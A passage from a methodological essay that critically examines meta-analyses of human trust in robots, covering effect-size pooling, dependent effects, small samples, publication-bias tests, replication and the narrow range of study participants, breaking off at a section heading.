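An r of 0.60 corresponds to a d of 1.5. Ross found a difference of about one standard deviation between aids with 95% and 75% accuracy, which corresponds to an r of about 0.45. So a typical later study would have found a stronger effect than Ross did. This is quite possible if experimenters used robots that failed more conspicuously. It is also possible that more of the later correlations are between two answers on the same questionnaire, one about how well the robot performs and one about how much the person trusts it. Someone who likes the robot may rate it highly on both.

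Separating these explanations would require comparing the two lists of effects study by study. The 2021 analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, is also not an independent check on the 2011 one, because it used the earlier analysis as its basis. Its abstract describes the three categories of antecedent as validated, but reviewers sorted the studies into those categories themselves, and a significant average effect in each category doesn't show that this was the right way to sort them.

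Still, the later figures would improve on the earlier ones by providing decent evidence that performance has a stronger average relationship with trust than attributes do. The interval for performance, 0.54 to 0.65, lies wholly above the one for attributes, 0.37 to 0.52. The human and environmental intervals overlap too much to rank.

The published interval also allows a rough estimate of how much the effect of performance varies. If it comes from a random-effects model with 66 independent studies of similar size, the pooled estimate has a standard error of about 0.044 on Fisher's transformed scale, whereas sampling error alone would give 0.017. The excess implies that the true values have a standard deviation of about 0.32 on that scale. Converting back to correlations gives a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.87, which more studies would do little to narrow. Better performance would go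 with higher trust in almost all settings, but the relationship would range from negligible to very strong.

### Several effects from one study

Many studies supply more than one effect. The 2016 group differences average more than five per study, and Zhou and colleagues report 3.2. In 2011 the usual answer in the tables was to average them within each study. A multilevel model keeps them separate but adds a layer to the random-effects equation:

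Yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is effect i from study j. The term uⱼ is the distance between that study's own average and the overall mean μ, wᵢⱼ is the distance between the effect's true value and its study's average, and εᵢⱼ is chance error. Effects from the same study share the same u. If k studies supply m effects each, the variance of the pooled effect is roughly

τ² / k + ω² / (k × m) + (v / (k × m)) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

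where τ² and ω² are the variances of u and w, v is the sampling variance of one effect, and ρ is the correlation between chance errors within a study. Taking more effects from each study shrinks the second term. It hardly shrinks the third if ρ is high, and it leaves the first unchanged.

Analysts rarely know ρ. Stower and colleagues used a multilevel model and had to fill in an assumed structure for the correlated errors, because few studies report what is needed to calculate it. Robust variance estimation is a way to get a usable standard error even if the assumption is wrong. It adds up the deviations within each study before squaring them:

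Var(M) = Σⱼ [Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ × (Yᵢⱼ − M)]² / (ΣWᵢⱼ)²

Suppose that study P reports effects of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, study Q reports 0.3 and study R reports 0.2. With equal weights, the average is 0.64. An analyst who treats these as five independent results gets a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.09. An analyst who allows for dependence within studies first sums each study's deviations from the average, which gives 0.78 for P, −0.34 for Q and −0.44 for R. A common correction for few studies multiplies the variance by k / (k − 1), where k is the number of studies, and brings the standard error to 0.23. With a t-multiplier of 4.30 for three studies, the interval runs from −0.37 to 1.65. The first interval excludes zero only because it treats P's three effects as independent results.

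Neither method can make up for studies that nobody has run. Robust estimation in particular works best with many studies, because it estimates the size of the errors from how much the studies differ. With three or four, even the corrected standard error is unreliable. Both methods also usually account only for dependence among effects from the same study. In the sample of McKenna and colleagues, two of the five studies of economic games come from the same pair of researchers. A peculiarity of those researchers' task or robot could affect both studies, but a model that groups effects by study would still treat the two as independent.

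McKenna and colleagues fitted a three-level model but preferred a two-level one because it seemed to describe the data better. The two-level model treats each effect as if it came from a separate study. But one experiment in the meta-analysis supplies three comparisons among the same three groups, and several others compare two treatments with the same control group. Effects that share participants are not independent, even if a test of fit shows that the extra layer of variance is unnecessary.

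The analysis of children's trust shows how unstable estimates can be when there are few studies. When Stower and colleagues analyzed trust in competence alone, humanlike robots had a small advantage of 0.17 (interval −0.07 to 0.41). When they analyzed competence and social trust in one model, the estimate for competence became −0.26 (interval −0.45 to −0.07). The abstract reports the second result as tentative evidence that humanlike features reduce trust in competence.

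A single result may have caused the reversal. The degrees of freedom (the number of effects minus the number of averages estimated) imply that the combined model used one effect fewer than the two separate analyses together. The estimate for robots that make errors also dropped from 1.80 to 0.20 between the two models. The loss of one large result on errors would explain both changes. Whether or not that happened, the sign of this average is weak guidance for a designer of robots for schools.

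### What goes into a category

A statistical model can't correct the reviewers' labels. Stower and colleagues grouped robots that make errors with humanlike robots, because earlier research had found that errors make robots seem more human. A positive effect of "humanlike" features therefore sometimes means that children trusted a faulty robot more than one that worked. Someone choosing a robot's face would not expect the same average to include the effect of a robot's mistakes.

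The main conclusion of McKenna and colleagues depends even more on the labels. They sorted studies by what made the participant vulnerable: a robot of uncertain competence, a request for personal information, a financial game or a large robot close by. The first category averaged 0.49, and the others averaged 0.26, 0.26 and 0.13. They conclude that the result indicates that reliability is important, and that research should concentrate on robot performance.

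Their own test for differences between the four categories found no good evidence of any (p = 0.53). A second test was highly significant, but it checked only whether all four averages could be zero, not whether they differed from each other.

Most experiments in the first category also didn't vary how well the robot performed. They compared a tablet with a robot giving the same sort of instruction, averted gaze with constant gaze, a plain voice with a male or female one, and neutral remarks with remarks in which the robot admitted weakness. The closest to a test of performance compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not. Its effect was 3.03, and McKenna and colleagues removed it as an outlier. The remaining experiments may provide useful evidence about how robots should look and talk, but they provide very little about reliability.

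They removed three other effects as well. With all 36 effects, the average was 0.36 and the prediction interval ran from −0.74 to 1.45. Without the four, the average was 0.33 and the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.78. They published both versions and acknowledged that removing outliers is controversial. An extreme result can be a mistake or a sign that some robots or tasks produce very different effects. Removing it makes the remaining results more consistent in either case.

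### One factor with ninety studies

Explainability is the factor with the most studies, and its average correlation with trust is small. Atf and Lewis report it as 0.194 in their text and 0.196 in their table. The fixed-effect figures imply a total of roughly 35,000 participants. Heterogeneity is high, with an I² of 78%.

Their table gives a T² of 0.009. Assuming this is on Fisher's scale, the prediction interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.37. Explanations would therefore be associated with slightly to moderately higher trust in nearly all similar settings, but a large gain would be unlikely.

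The 90 studies used such different methods that it's unclear what they have in common. Some used software that estimates which inputs drove a decision, some used models simple enough to inspect, and others used images showing what a neural network responded to. Users saw dashboards, written explanations or charts. Atf and Lewis do not publish separate averages for these methods or formats, so the overall average can't help someone choose between a chart and a written explanation.

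It is also unclear how some of the studies measured trust. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, but they describe 30 of the 90 included studies as using methods such as interviews and user observation. Those studies may also have reported numbers, but without knowing how interviews produced correlations, it is hard to tell whether a third of the pool measured the same thing as the rest. The article also gives two test statistics for the pooled correlation, 17.1 and 7.7, and only the first fits the published interval.

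Zhou and colleagues kept outcomes more separate, analyzing what people said about trust apart from what they did. They found little average difference between machine and human partners on either. The difference, machine minus human, was −0.11 for stated trust (interval −0.23 to 0.01, 25 studies) and −0.02 for trusting behavior (interval −0.16 to 0.12, 18 studies). They also calculated how strongly the data favored no difference over some difference. The support was strong for behavior but ambiguous for stated trust.

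These averages agree with Ross's finding that students trusted supposed human teammates about as much as robots. But the studies of stated trust differ considerably, with an I² of 77%. A rough calculation from the published interval and I², treating the 25 studies as equally precise, gives a prediction interval from −0.65 to 0.43, so people would trust the machine clearly less than a person in some settings and clearly more in others. Zhou and colleagues looked for features of the studies that might explain such differences, but only for responses with at least ten studies. For responses with five or six, they could report that results varied but couldn't investigate why.

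### Averages as inputs to a simulation

Meta-analyses can supply the numbers needed to model human-robot teams. Kalluri simulated teams of two to ten people and robots, giving each person a trust score from 0 to 100 that rises when a robot succeeds and falls when it fails. To check the model, Kalluri varied one factor at a time over its full range, calculated its correlation with trust, and compared the result with the 2021 averages. A factor passed if the simulated correlation fell inside the published confidence interval.

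Reliability, transparency, communication and propensity to trust passed, while warmth, expertise, experience with robots and the amount of collaboration did not. Reliability was closest, at 0.59 against a target of 0.60.

Kalluri argues that earlier simulations took their parameters from theory or plausibility without systematically checking them against data. Checking a simulation against the meta-analysis's averages is better than not checking it at all, and anyone can see where the simulation failed. But using those averages as targets leaves out much of the uncertainty in the meta-analysis.

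Transparency, warmth and communication all have the same target correlation, 0.45, and the same interval, because that is the average for robot attributes as a whole. The average is not evidence that each of the three has that correlation. Warmth might have a true correlation of 0.20 and transparency 0.60, and the simulation would then pass or fail for the wrong reasons. The target for collaboration is likewise the average of eight studies of team factors in general.

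The confidence interval is also the wrong test for a particular team, since a realistic simulation of one factory or army unit could easily fall outside it. Less evidence also makes the test easier to pass, because it widens the interval. The interval for team factors, for example, is 0.23 wide, about twice as wide as the one for performance. If the test instead used the rough prediction interval for performance, from 0.04 to 0.87, almost any simulation in which reliability helped would pass.

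Even the close match for reliability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation depends on how much the factor varies. A simulation that runs from useless robots to perfect ones will usually give a higher correlation than an experiment that compares 75% with 95% accuracy, even if people respond to reliability in the same way. Interpreting the match requires knowing the range of reliability in the pooled studies.

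Kalluri uses some of the same numbers both to build the model and to check its output. One is the finding, which Kalluri attributes to the 2021 meta-analysis, that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. In the simulations, the total trust lost divided by the total gained averaged 0.31, far below the benchmark of 1.5. Kalluri's explanation is that the robots succeeded often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. That is reasonable, but it means that a ratio for single events can't serve as a benchmark for a ratio of totals, which also depends on how often the robots fail.

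Kalluri recommends using the simulation to find cases of overtrust and undertrust before a team starts work. In one scenario, where robots were 40% reliable, people began with a trust score of 70 and ended with an average of 73. In another, where robots were 90% reliable, they began with 20 and ended with 38. Much of the final difference therefore existed from the start. A manager who saw only the final scores might conclude that reliability hardly matters, the opposite of the pooled result that the model had closely matched.

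Kalluri has published the code, so a user could carry the uncertainty into the forecasts by drawing a target correlation for each factor from its prediction interval, refitting the model, and repeating this many times. The results would probably vary a great deal for factors with few studies, and the user would see how much a forecast depends on the choice of a single average.

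## Small samples and unpublished results

Prediction intervals and larger pools do not correct a pooled average that is too high. The average can be considerably inflated when experiments are small and those with weak results tend to be missing from the pool. Small experiments alone make the average imprecise without pushing it up, and losing weak results does little harm when experiments are large.

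### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Detecting an effect usually means getting a statistically significant result, one so far from zero that a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

Suppose a friendlier voice really raises trust in a robot by 0.50 standard deviations. An experimenter lets 20 people hear the friendly voice and 20 others a neutral one. The smallest significant difference is then

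t × √(2 / n) = 2.02 × √(2 / 20) = 0.64

where n is the number of people in each group and t is the cutoff from the t-distribution. Only about a third of such experiments reach it. Because the true effect is 0.50, every one that does so overstates the truth, and together they average about 0.85. Larger groups reduce the problem.

| True effect d = 0.50 | 20 people per group | 64 people per group |
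|---|---|---|
| Power | 34% | 80% |
| Smallest significant d | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Average of the significant results | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Pooled effect, all results in the pool | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled effect, all significant results but only a third of the others | 0.64 | 0.54 |

When every result is included, the small experiments' overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If two thirds of the non-significant results are missing, the average is 28% too high for the small experiments and 8% too high for the large ones.

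Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, use the same benchmark of 64 people per group, which gives 80% power, the conventional minimum, to detect an effect of 0.50. With 30 per group, power drops to about 48%. They advise anyone who gets a significant result from a study that small to add that the true effect may be smaller.

They also write that underpowered studies are more likely to reach significance. Such studies are in fact less likely to, but their significant results are less trustworthy. Suppose half of the ideas that researchers test are true. With 80% power, about 6% of significant results are false positives. With 34% power, the figure is about 13%, because there are fewer true positives but just as many false ones.

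### How small the studies are

*Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) examined nine recent meta-analyses of experiments with robots and gives a median sample size for four of them. Only one of the four, a meta-analysis of studies with children by Stower and colleagues, is about trust, but the others cover similar research.

| Topic of the meta-analysis | Studies | Participants | Median per study |
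|---|---|---|---|
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 977 | 29 |
| Personal space around robots | 27 | 1,299 | 37 |
| Robot design at work | 81 | 2,245 | 22 |
| Unease at humanlike robots (the "uncanny valley") | 49 | 3,556 | 21 |

In a fifth meta-analysis, on cognitive training with robots, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. Total participant counts can be misleading. The uncanny-valley studies average 73 participants, but half had 21 or fewer, so a few large studies must account for most of the total.

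These sample sizes are totals per study, and whether one is too small depends on the study's design. An experiment that splits 29 children into two groups has about 25% power to detect an effect of 0.50, and only an observed difference of 0.76 or more would be significant. In many experiments, though, each participant meets both robots, which removes much of the variation between people. If a child's ratings of the two robots correlate at 0.5, 29 children give about 74% power to detect the same effect.

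Research that doesn't need a physical robot often has larger samples. Zhou and colleagues pooled studies comparing human partners with robots, chatbots and virtual characters. These studies average 164 participants and range from 8 to 945. The 90 explainability studies seem to average almost 400. Even 164 people in two groups are too few to study subtle effects reliably, because they give only about 25% power to detect a standardized difference of 0.20.

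Researchers could allow for this by calculating in advance how many participants they need, but they rarely report doing so. Bartlett and colleagues checked papers from two conferences on human-robot interaction, one from 2019 and one from 2020. Of 68 papers with experiments on people, three reported a power analysis done in advance, and two reported one done only afterwards. The three papers covered five studies, four of which recruited more people than they needed. The fifth had 49 participants, and its paper gave the required number only as under 250.

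One of the three papers covers three studies that were each planned for 32 people and recruited 47, 51 and 72. These numbers match those of a replication project that Leichtmann and colleagues describe, so this paper, one of the few with a planned sample size, probably reports a repeat of earlier work. A study without a power analysis wasn't necessarily too small, but readers must work out its power for themselves.

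### What happened when researchers repeated experiments

If small experiments exaggerate effects, larger repetitions should find weaker ones. This happened in psychology, where a large project in 2015 successfully repeated only 39 of 100 findings. Far fewer experiments with robots have been repeated, but one repetition clearly shows the same pattern.

Ullman and colleagues doubted their earlier study of trust in a robot, which had 42 participants. They repeated it with the same robot and 200 people, with a different robot and 140 people, and online with 396 people. Most of the original results did not reappear in any of the three repetitions, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. A change of robot cannot explain the failure, because one repetition used the same robot.

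The other replications that Leichtmann and colleagues describe are harder to interpret. One team tested whether people give a robot more flattering answers, as earlier participants had done with a computer, and found no significant effect among 107 people. Another team replaced a physical robot with a virtual-reality copy and did not reproduce the original result. With only 38 participants, they could easily have missed a real effect, and people may respond differently to a virtual robot.

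The three-site project was more successful. Teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico found the joint Simon effect, a pattern in reaction times that appears when two partners share a task, with a robot as one of the partners. They also wanted to study how participants perceived the robot, but two sites lost the data.

In *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, Gunes, Broz and colleagues describe some more encouraging cases from a 2020 conference that invited replications. One team took a method in which children learn handwriting by teaching a robot and successfully adapted it for Kazakh. Another confirmed in Europe that a car with a hidden driver can pass for a driverless one. A third studied a robot that coordinates its gaze with people's. Adults who watched the robot felt it was more socially present, but the result did not hold for children who interacted with it.

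Researchers chose these few projects for many different reasons, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the field. Some projects changed the robot, the participants and the setting at once. When such a study fails, the original result may have been false, or it may have been true only in its original setting.

### How results go missing

Meta-analyses can miss results from studies that were never published. Journals prefer new and significant findings, so a researcher who finds that a friendly robot made no difference to trust may not publish the experiment. Searching dissertations can recover some of these studies, but not those that exist only as data on someone's computer.

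A published study can also leave out results. An experimenter may measure trust, liking, comfort and willingness to use the robot again, then report only the two that changed. A reviewer will struggle to notice the missing outcomes unless the article describes everything the experimenter measured.

Some articles report a result, such as "there was no significant difference in trust", without a mean or standard deviation, so reviewers who require statistics have to drop the result. Zhou and colleagues excluded 25 articles because of missing or unsuitable statistics. For 16 of them, they could approximate at least some effects, which they added as a check.

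The main results, including those on trust, held up. But the finding that machines seem less socially present than people, with an effect of −0.28, depended on how missing non-significant results were filled in. McKenna and colleagues dropped most of their 85 candidate articles because of incomplete statistics, and could have lost many weak results by doing so.

Flexible analysis changes the result instead of hiding it. An experimenter can exclude some participants, add a control variable or look at men and women separately, then keep the version that gives a significant effect. Leichtmann and colleagues illustrate the risk with five tests, each of which has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

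1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 0.23

So an experimenter could make almost any new feature of a robot look good by asking enough questions about it. Experimenters may do this unintentionally, because people easily find reasons to doubt a disappointing analysis. In the meta-analysis on personal space, the reviewers found studies that ran many tests or added control variables without a theoretical reason, and they sometimes couldn't tell whether a study had reported every result.

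Unpublished studies and flexible analysis need different remedies. Finding every unpublished thesis would add missing results to a meta-analysis, but it would not correct an effect that an experimenter had inflated by choosing among analyses.

### Searching for gaps in a funnel

Reviewers cannot see missing studies, so they look for signs of them among the published ones. They usually start with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. Large studies sit close together at the top, and small ones spread out toward the bottom. If small studies with weak results are missing, one lower corner is empty. Interpreting the gap this way assumes that small and large studies would otherwise have the same average effect.

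Egger's regression replaces visual judgment with a line:

Yᵢ = a + b × SEᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error. If b differs clearly from zero, the effects vary with the studies' precision. For positive effects, a positive b means smaller studies found larger effects.

The three invented reliability experiments, with 200, 100 and 40 participants and effects of 0.20, 0.60 and 1.10, lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 5.3. Yet the result of the classic version of the test is not significant (p = 0.09), because three points leave only one degree of freedom. The line also gives an absurd corrected estimate. It predicts an effect of −0.53 for an infinitely large study, which would mean that reliable robots reduce trust.

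Small studies may also find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. An experimenter with 40 participants may put a robot in the room with them, while one with 400 may show them a video online. If people respond more strongly to a robot that is physically present, the small study will correctly find a larger effect. Statisticians therefore call the pattern "small-study effects" and treat publication bias as one possible explanation.

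Trim-and-fill is a method for estimating how many studies are missing. The analyst removes the most extreme studies from the fuller side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and recalculates the center. They then put the removed studies back, add a mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculate the average. This assumes that the complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the most extreme ones on one side. When true effects differ a lot between settings, the method can add studies that never existed or fail to detect missing ones.

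Selection models describe the publication process directly. In a simple one, every significant result is published, and a non-significant result is published with probability ω. The analyst estimates ω, the average effect and the heterogeneity together. In the table above, ω is one third. The model does not require small and large studies to have the same average effect. However, the analyst must describe the selection correctly, and usually assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution.

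Six small studies can hardly distinguish a large effect with no selective publication from a moderate effect with a lot of it. Suppose six studies of a factor each have 20 people per group, and five of them are significant. If the true effect is 0.85, about three quarters of such studies should be significant, so five out of six is unsurprising. If the true effect is 0.50, five significant results should come with about ten non-significant ones, so about nine studies are missing.

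The Cochrane Handbook, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends funnel-plot tests only when there are at least ten studies. Even with ten, the tests can easily miss real bias. A single trust factor usually has fewer than ten studies, so for most factors no test can settle whether the published average is too high.

### What the trust syntheses checked

Neither the 2011 article by Hancock and colleagues nor the longer technical report describes a formal test for publication bias in its methods or results. The two experiments on robot performance were too few for such a test to be useful. A test on all eleven experiments would have combined different factors, some of which, such as culture, have no natural direction. If reviewers record any difference on such a factor as positive, the funnel plot will look lopsided even if no study is missing.

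Their search included dissertations and technical reports. With so few studies, this was a more useful defense against publication bias than any statistical test. Kidd's near-zero difference between men and women, for example, came from a master's thesis and might never have reached a journal. A broad search does not, however, correct for flexible analysis.

Atf and Lewis searched only journal and conference papers for studies of explainability. They concluded that there was little publication bias because their funnel plot looked symmetrical, but they report no statistical test, although 90 studies were enough for one. They also cite as evidence against bias that most points fall inside the funnel, but the share of points inside depends mainly on how much the studies vary. With the heterogeneity they report, about a third of the points should fall outside a funnel based on sampling error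 alone, whether or not any studies are missing.

Their search also required both "explainability" and "trust" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. A paper that found explanations didn't change trust may mention trust only in its results, so the search could have missed findings that would lower the average.

The explainability studies, however, seem fairly large. With 390 participants, a correlation of 0.10 is significant, and a study has about 97% power to detect a true correlation of 0.19. If most of the studies are near that size, a preference for publishing significant results could not have inflated the average much. The small published correlation is therefore more believable than if it came from studies with 30 people each.

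Zhou and colleagues did the most thorough checks for publication bias. They examined funnel plots and ran a version of Egger's test that allows for several effects from one study. They checked only outcomes with at least ten studies, which excluded ten of their 23 outcomes but neither of the two trust outcomes. They report minimal risk of publication bias, but trusting behavior had only 18 studies, and a non-significant test on that many is weak evidence that there is no bias.

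Publication bias may not make a funnel plot lopsided when studies compare trust in machines with trust in people. A finding that people trust machines less is interesting, and so is a finding that they trust machines more. If journals favored both over a finding of no difference, the missing studies would come from the middle. The average could then stay close to the truth while the spread between studies looked too large. Zhou and colleagues searched only peer-reviewed papers, so they could not compare published results with unpublished ones.

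### When two tests disagree

Even with hundreds of studies, it can remain unclear whether the results are biased. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for papers, screen them, extract the results and update the averages. It covers how well people and generative AI perform together and excludes papers that measured only subjective experience, so it is not evidence about trust. But its October 2026 version, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers, is much larger than any trust synthesis.

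People working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Smaller experiments tended to show larger gains (Egger's test, p < 0.001). Yet trim-and-fill, a correction for missing studies, added none, so the corrected average was also 0.53.

Both results can be correct, because the methods test for different patterns. Imagine that large experiments find effects of −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, medium ones −0.1, 0.5 and 1.1, and small ones 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as experiments get smaller, but the nine effects together are symmetrical around 0.5. Trim-and-fill checks for too many extreme results on one side, so it would remove none of them. With hundreds of experiments showing the same pattern, Egger's test would easily detect the rise.

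In the real data, about 93% of the variation between results reflects true differences rather than sampling error. This much variation can prevent trim-and-fill from detecting missing studies. It also leads a random-effects model to give small and large experiments similar weights, so the center of the funnel plot is already shifted toward the small experiments' results.

The slope may still not come from publication bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found smaller gains among crowdworkers than among other participants. If experiments with crowdworkers are also larger, which is likely because recruiting online is cheap, the kind of participant could produce the slope. Some of it may even be arithmetic. The variance of d in two equal groups with N people in total is about

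4 / N + d² / (2N)

so a larger observed effect automatically gets a somewhat larger standard error.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that trim-and-fill does not remove the concern. They included only peer-reviewed work in English and left out preprints and theses, which would have helped check it. A sensible next step would be to test whether the slope remains after separating crowdworkers from other participants.

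Their other main outcome compares the combination with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, and the combination did worse by 0.35. Egger's test gave p = 0.098 for this outcome, and trim-and-fill again added no studies. If researchers prefer to publish successful teamwork, the true average would be even lower, so this bias cannot explain the negative result.

### Is low power the wrong thing to worry about?

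Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, argues that generalizing results may be a bigger problem for research on robots than replicating them. People's responses to a robot depend on their backgrounds, the task, the surroundings and how someone introduces the robot, so many results would not carry over to other groups or tasks, even if the experiment was large. Fischer compares a controlled experiment to finding a protein that stops a virus in a petri dish, which is valuable but doesn't show that the protein would work as a cure in a body.

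Demanding large samples could make the research less realistic. Fischer writes that requiring 64 people per condition would make field studies almost impossible, because many workplaces have fewer employees than that and a school class has 20 to 30 children. Researchers would turn to laboratory studies, where volunteers are curious about robots and have nothing else to do. Fischer cannot think of any study of human-robot interaction with that many people per condition, but knows of many smaller ones from which researchers learned something.

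Larger studies do exist. Ross had about a hundred people per reliability condition, but they watched videos, which somewhat supports Fischer's point about realism. Fischer is also right that larger samples do not reduce the variation between settings.

Small studies are also bad at showing that context matters. Suppose two experiments with 20 people per group take place in different settings, and the true effect is 0.50 in both. The difference between their results has a standard error of about 0.45, so one could easily find 0.3 and the other 0.8. A reader might attribute this difference to the setting when it is due to chance. To have 80% power to detect a real difference of 0.50 between the effects in two settings, researchers need about 126 people in each of four groups, or roughly 500 altogether, though those participants need not all be in the same study.

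Despite what Fischer's criticism of large samples might suggest, Bartlett and colleagues accept small studies when participants are hard to find, provided the researchers report the power and word their conclusions cautiously. A study of a school class of 25 can contribute to a meta-analysis as long as its result is made available whatever it turns out to be. Selective reporting therefore seems a more serious problem for pooled evidence than small samples.

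### Preregistration and shared experiments

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, measures, planned sample and analysis before collecting data. Readers can then compare the article with the plan, which makes flexible analysis and missing outcomes easier to spot. Preregistration can also reveal that a study took place even if no article appeared. Writing in 2022, Leichtmann and colleagues found few preregistered studies of human-robot interaction, although the number was rising.

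The benefit of preregistration depends on how specific the plan is and whether anyone checks the article against it. A prediction such as "The robot's voice will affect trust" leaves the researcher free to choose among several questionnaires and ways of scoring them. Preregistration also does not make samples larger or oblige anyone to publish.

A power analysis based on an inflated effect gives too small a sample. A researcher who uses the 2011 average of 0.71 would recruit about 33 people per group for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.50, the power is about 52%, and a significant result will probably overestimate the effect again. Planning for the smallest effect that would matter in practice avoids this problem but usually requires more people.

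Leichtmann and colleagues also mention a proposal to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. This would reduce false alarms, but it makes sense only with larger samples, because it would make exaggeration worse in small studies. With 20 people per group, only an observed effect of 0.94 or more would be significant, and power for a true effect of 0.50 would fall to about 10%.

Multi-site studies get larger samples by running the same experiment in several laboratories and combining the data. The teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested 170 people in total, and they shared their code and details of the physical setup. Their project also gave some evidence on whether the effect held in different countries, which a single laboratory could not have provided.

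Three sites are still too few to estimate how much an effect varies, and sites that share a robot, a task and a questionnaire will probably agree more closely than independent studies would. Varying the task or robot between sites would answer more of Fischer's objection, but it would require more sites.

Robots make all this harder than it is in most of psychology. Gunes and colleagues explain that mass-produced robots suit exact repetitions but can be expensive and hard to modify, while another team may be unable to rebuild a custom robot. Software is another obstacle. Of 800 papers checked from a 2017 robotics conference, only 16 referred to code that the checkers could run, and only one of those programs worked without extensive extra effort.

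Showing people a robot online is much cheaper, so researchers can afford samples of several hundred, but it can change what the experiment measures. When researchers moved the hidden-driver experiment online, participants were less convinced that the car was driving itself than people who had encountered it on the street.

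## Students and crowdworkers as participants

Recruiting more people makes an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of people recruited. Researchers tend to study people who are nearby or easy to reach online, such as students and crowdworkers, while the people who use the machines may be soldiers, nurses or retirees. How much this mismatch matters depends on how the groups differ.

### Who takes part

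In *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?* (2023), Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra examined 827 studies in 749 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction from 2006 to 2022. The papers cover human-robot interaction in general, not only trust. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich and colleagues coined the term in 2010 for the societies that supply most participants in research on human behavior. Many of those participants are undergraduates.

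| Characteristic | Studies that report it | What those studies show |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 259 (31%) | 203 of 272 locations were Western, 112 of them in the United States |
| Nationality | 74 (9%) | 79% of participants with a known nationality were Western |
| Education | 270 (33%) | 239 studies had highly educated participants, 21 had participants with little education |
| Average age | 391 (47%) | The average was 24 or younger in 134 studies |
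| Familiarity with robots | 147 (18%) | 69 studies included people who knew robots, 97 included people who did not |
| Field of study or technical background | 71 (9%) | 50 studies included people from engineering, computing or similar fields |

These figures only partly support the common view that the field studies undergraduates. About two thirds of the studies that reported an average age had one above 24, and only 44 of the 332 studies that gave both a youngest and an oldest age had nobody over 24. However, the participants were highly educated, and only six of the 272 recorded locations were outside high-income countries.

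Americans made up 64% of the 9,977 participants whose nationality is known, about fifteen times their share of the world's population. But all 9,977 came from only 68 studies, which averaged 147 people each, so a few large surveys could account for much of the imbalance.

Research on trust in particular seems to come from similar regions. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Of these, 25 came from North America, Australasia, or Western, Northern or Southern Europe, and none came from Africa or South America.

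The gaps in reporting may be a bigger problem than the known imbalances. For 61% of the conference studies, Seaborn and colleagues found no information on participants' experience with computers or robots. Someone who knows why robots break down may react to a failure differently from someone who has never seen one, yet only six studies deliberately excluded people with robotics expertise. The studies that don't describe their participants' backgrounds probably aren't a random selection, because a team that recruits from its own department may be less likely to say so than one that recruits farmers or nurses.

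Page limits explain some of the omissions. Researchers reported location or nationality in 40% of studies in long papers and 24% of studies in papers of four pages or fewer. But stating the country takes only a few words, so a page limit is a weak reason to omit it.

### Higher trust or a stronger effect

Two populations can differ in how much they trust machines on average and in how strongly a factor, such as reliability, changes their trust. Suppose students and nurses try the same two robots and rate their trust from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The first row of the table gives the students' ratings, and the other two rows give two possible sets of ratings for the nurses.

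| Participants | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot | Effect of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Nurses who trust robots more | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Nurses who also respond less to reliability | 4.8 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

If the second row is correct, an experiment on students gives the wrong level of trust for nurses but the right effect of reliability. A pooled effect is an average of differences, so the extra 0.8 points cancels out. If the third row is correct, the effect in students is more than three times the effect in nurses. Nine studies of students and one equally large study of nurses would average 0.93, which is close to the students' effect but too far from the nurses' to be useful to a hospital. Without the nurses' study, the results might agree almost perfectly, which would hide the problem.

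A group's average trust can limit the effect a study measures. If nurses already rate an unreliable robot at 6.5 on a 7-point scale, they can't rate a reliable one more than half a point higher. The standardized effect, d, also depends on how much ratings vary within a group. A one-point difference gives a d of 1.0 among students with a standard deviation of 1.0, but only 0.71 in a more varied group with a standard deviation of 1.4. A pool of similar students can therefore produce a larger d than the general population would, even if reliability moves everyone's rating by the same number of points.

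Lee and See describe differences of both kinds. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans were more trusting of other people in general, which is a difference in level. In a study of online shopping, consumers from Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a simple website design, but the Finns were the most wary of a complex one and the Icelanders the least. Simplicity therefore had a larger effect on trust in Finland than in Iceland, and a designer in one country who relied on an average from the other would misjudge that effect.

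Individuals within one population differ in this way too. Lee and See cite several experiments in which some people's trust changed substantially with the machine's capability and other people's changed little. They suggest that generally trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a machine can do. Their possible example is an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. The experimenters had expected the opposite, which suggests that it is risky to predict how a population will respond from its general attitudes.

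### Pilots and students

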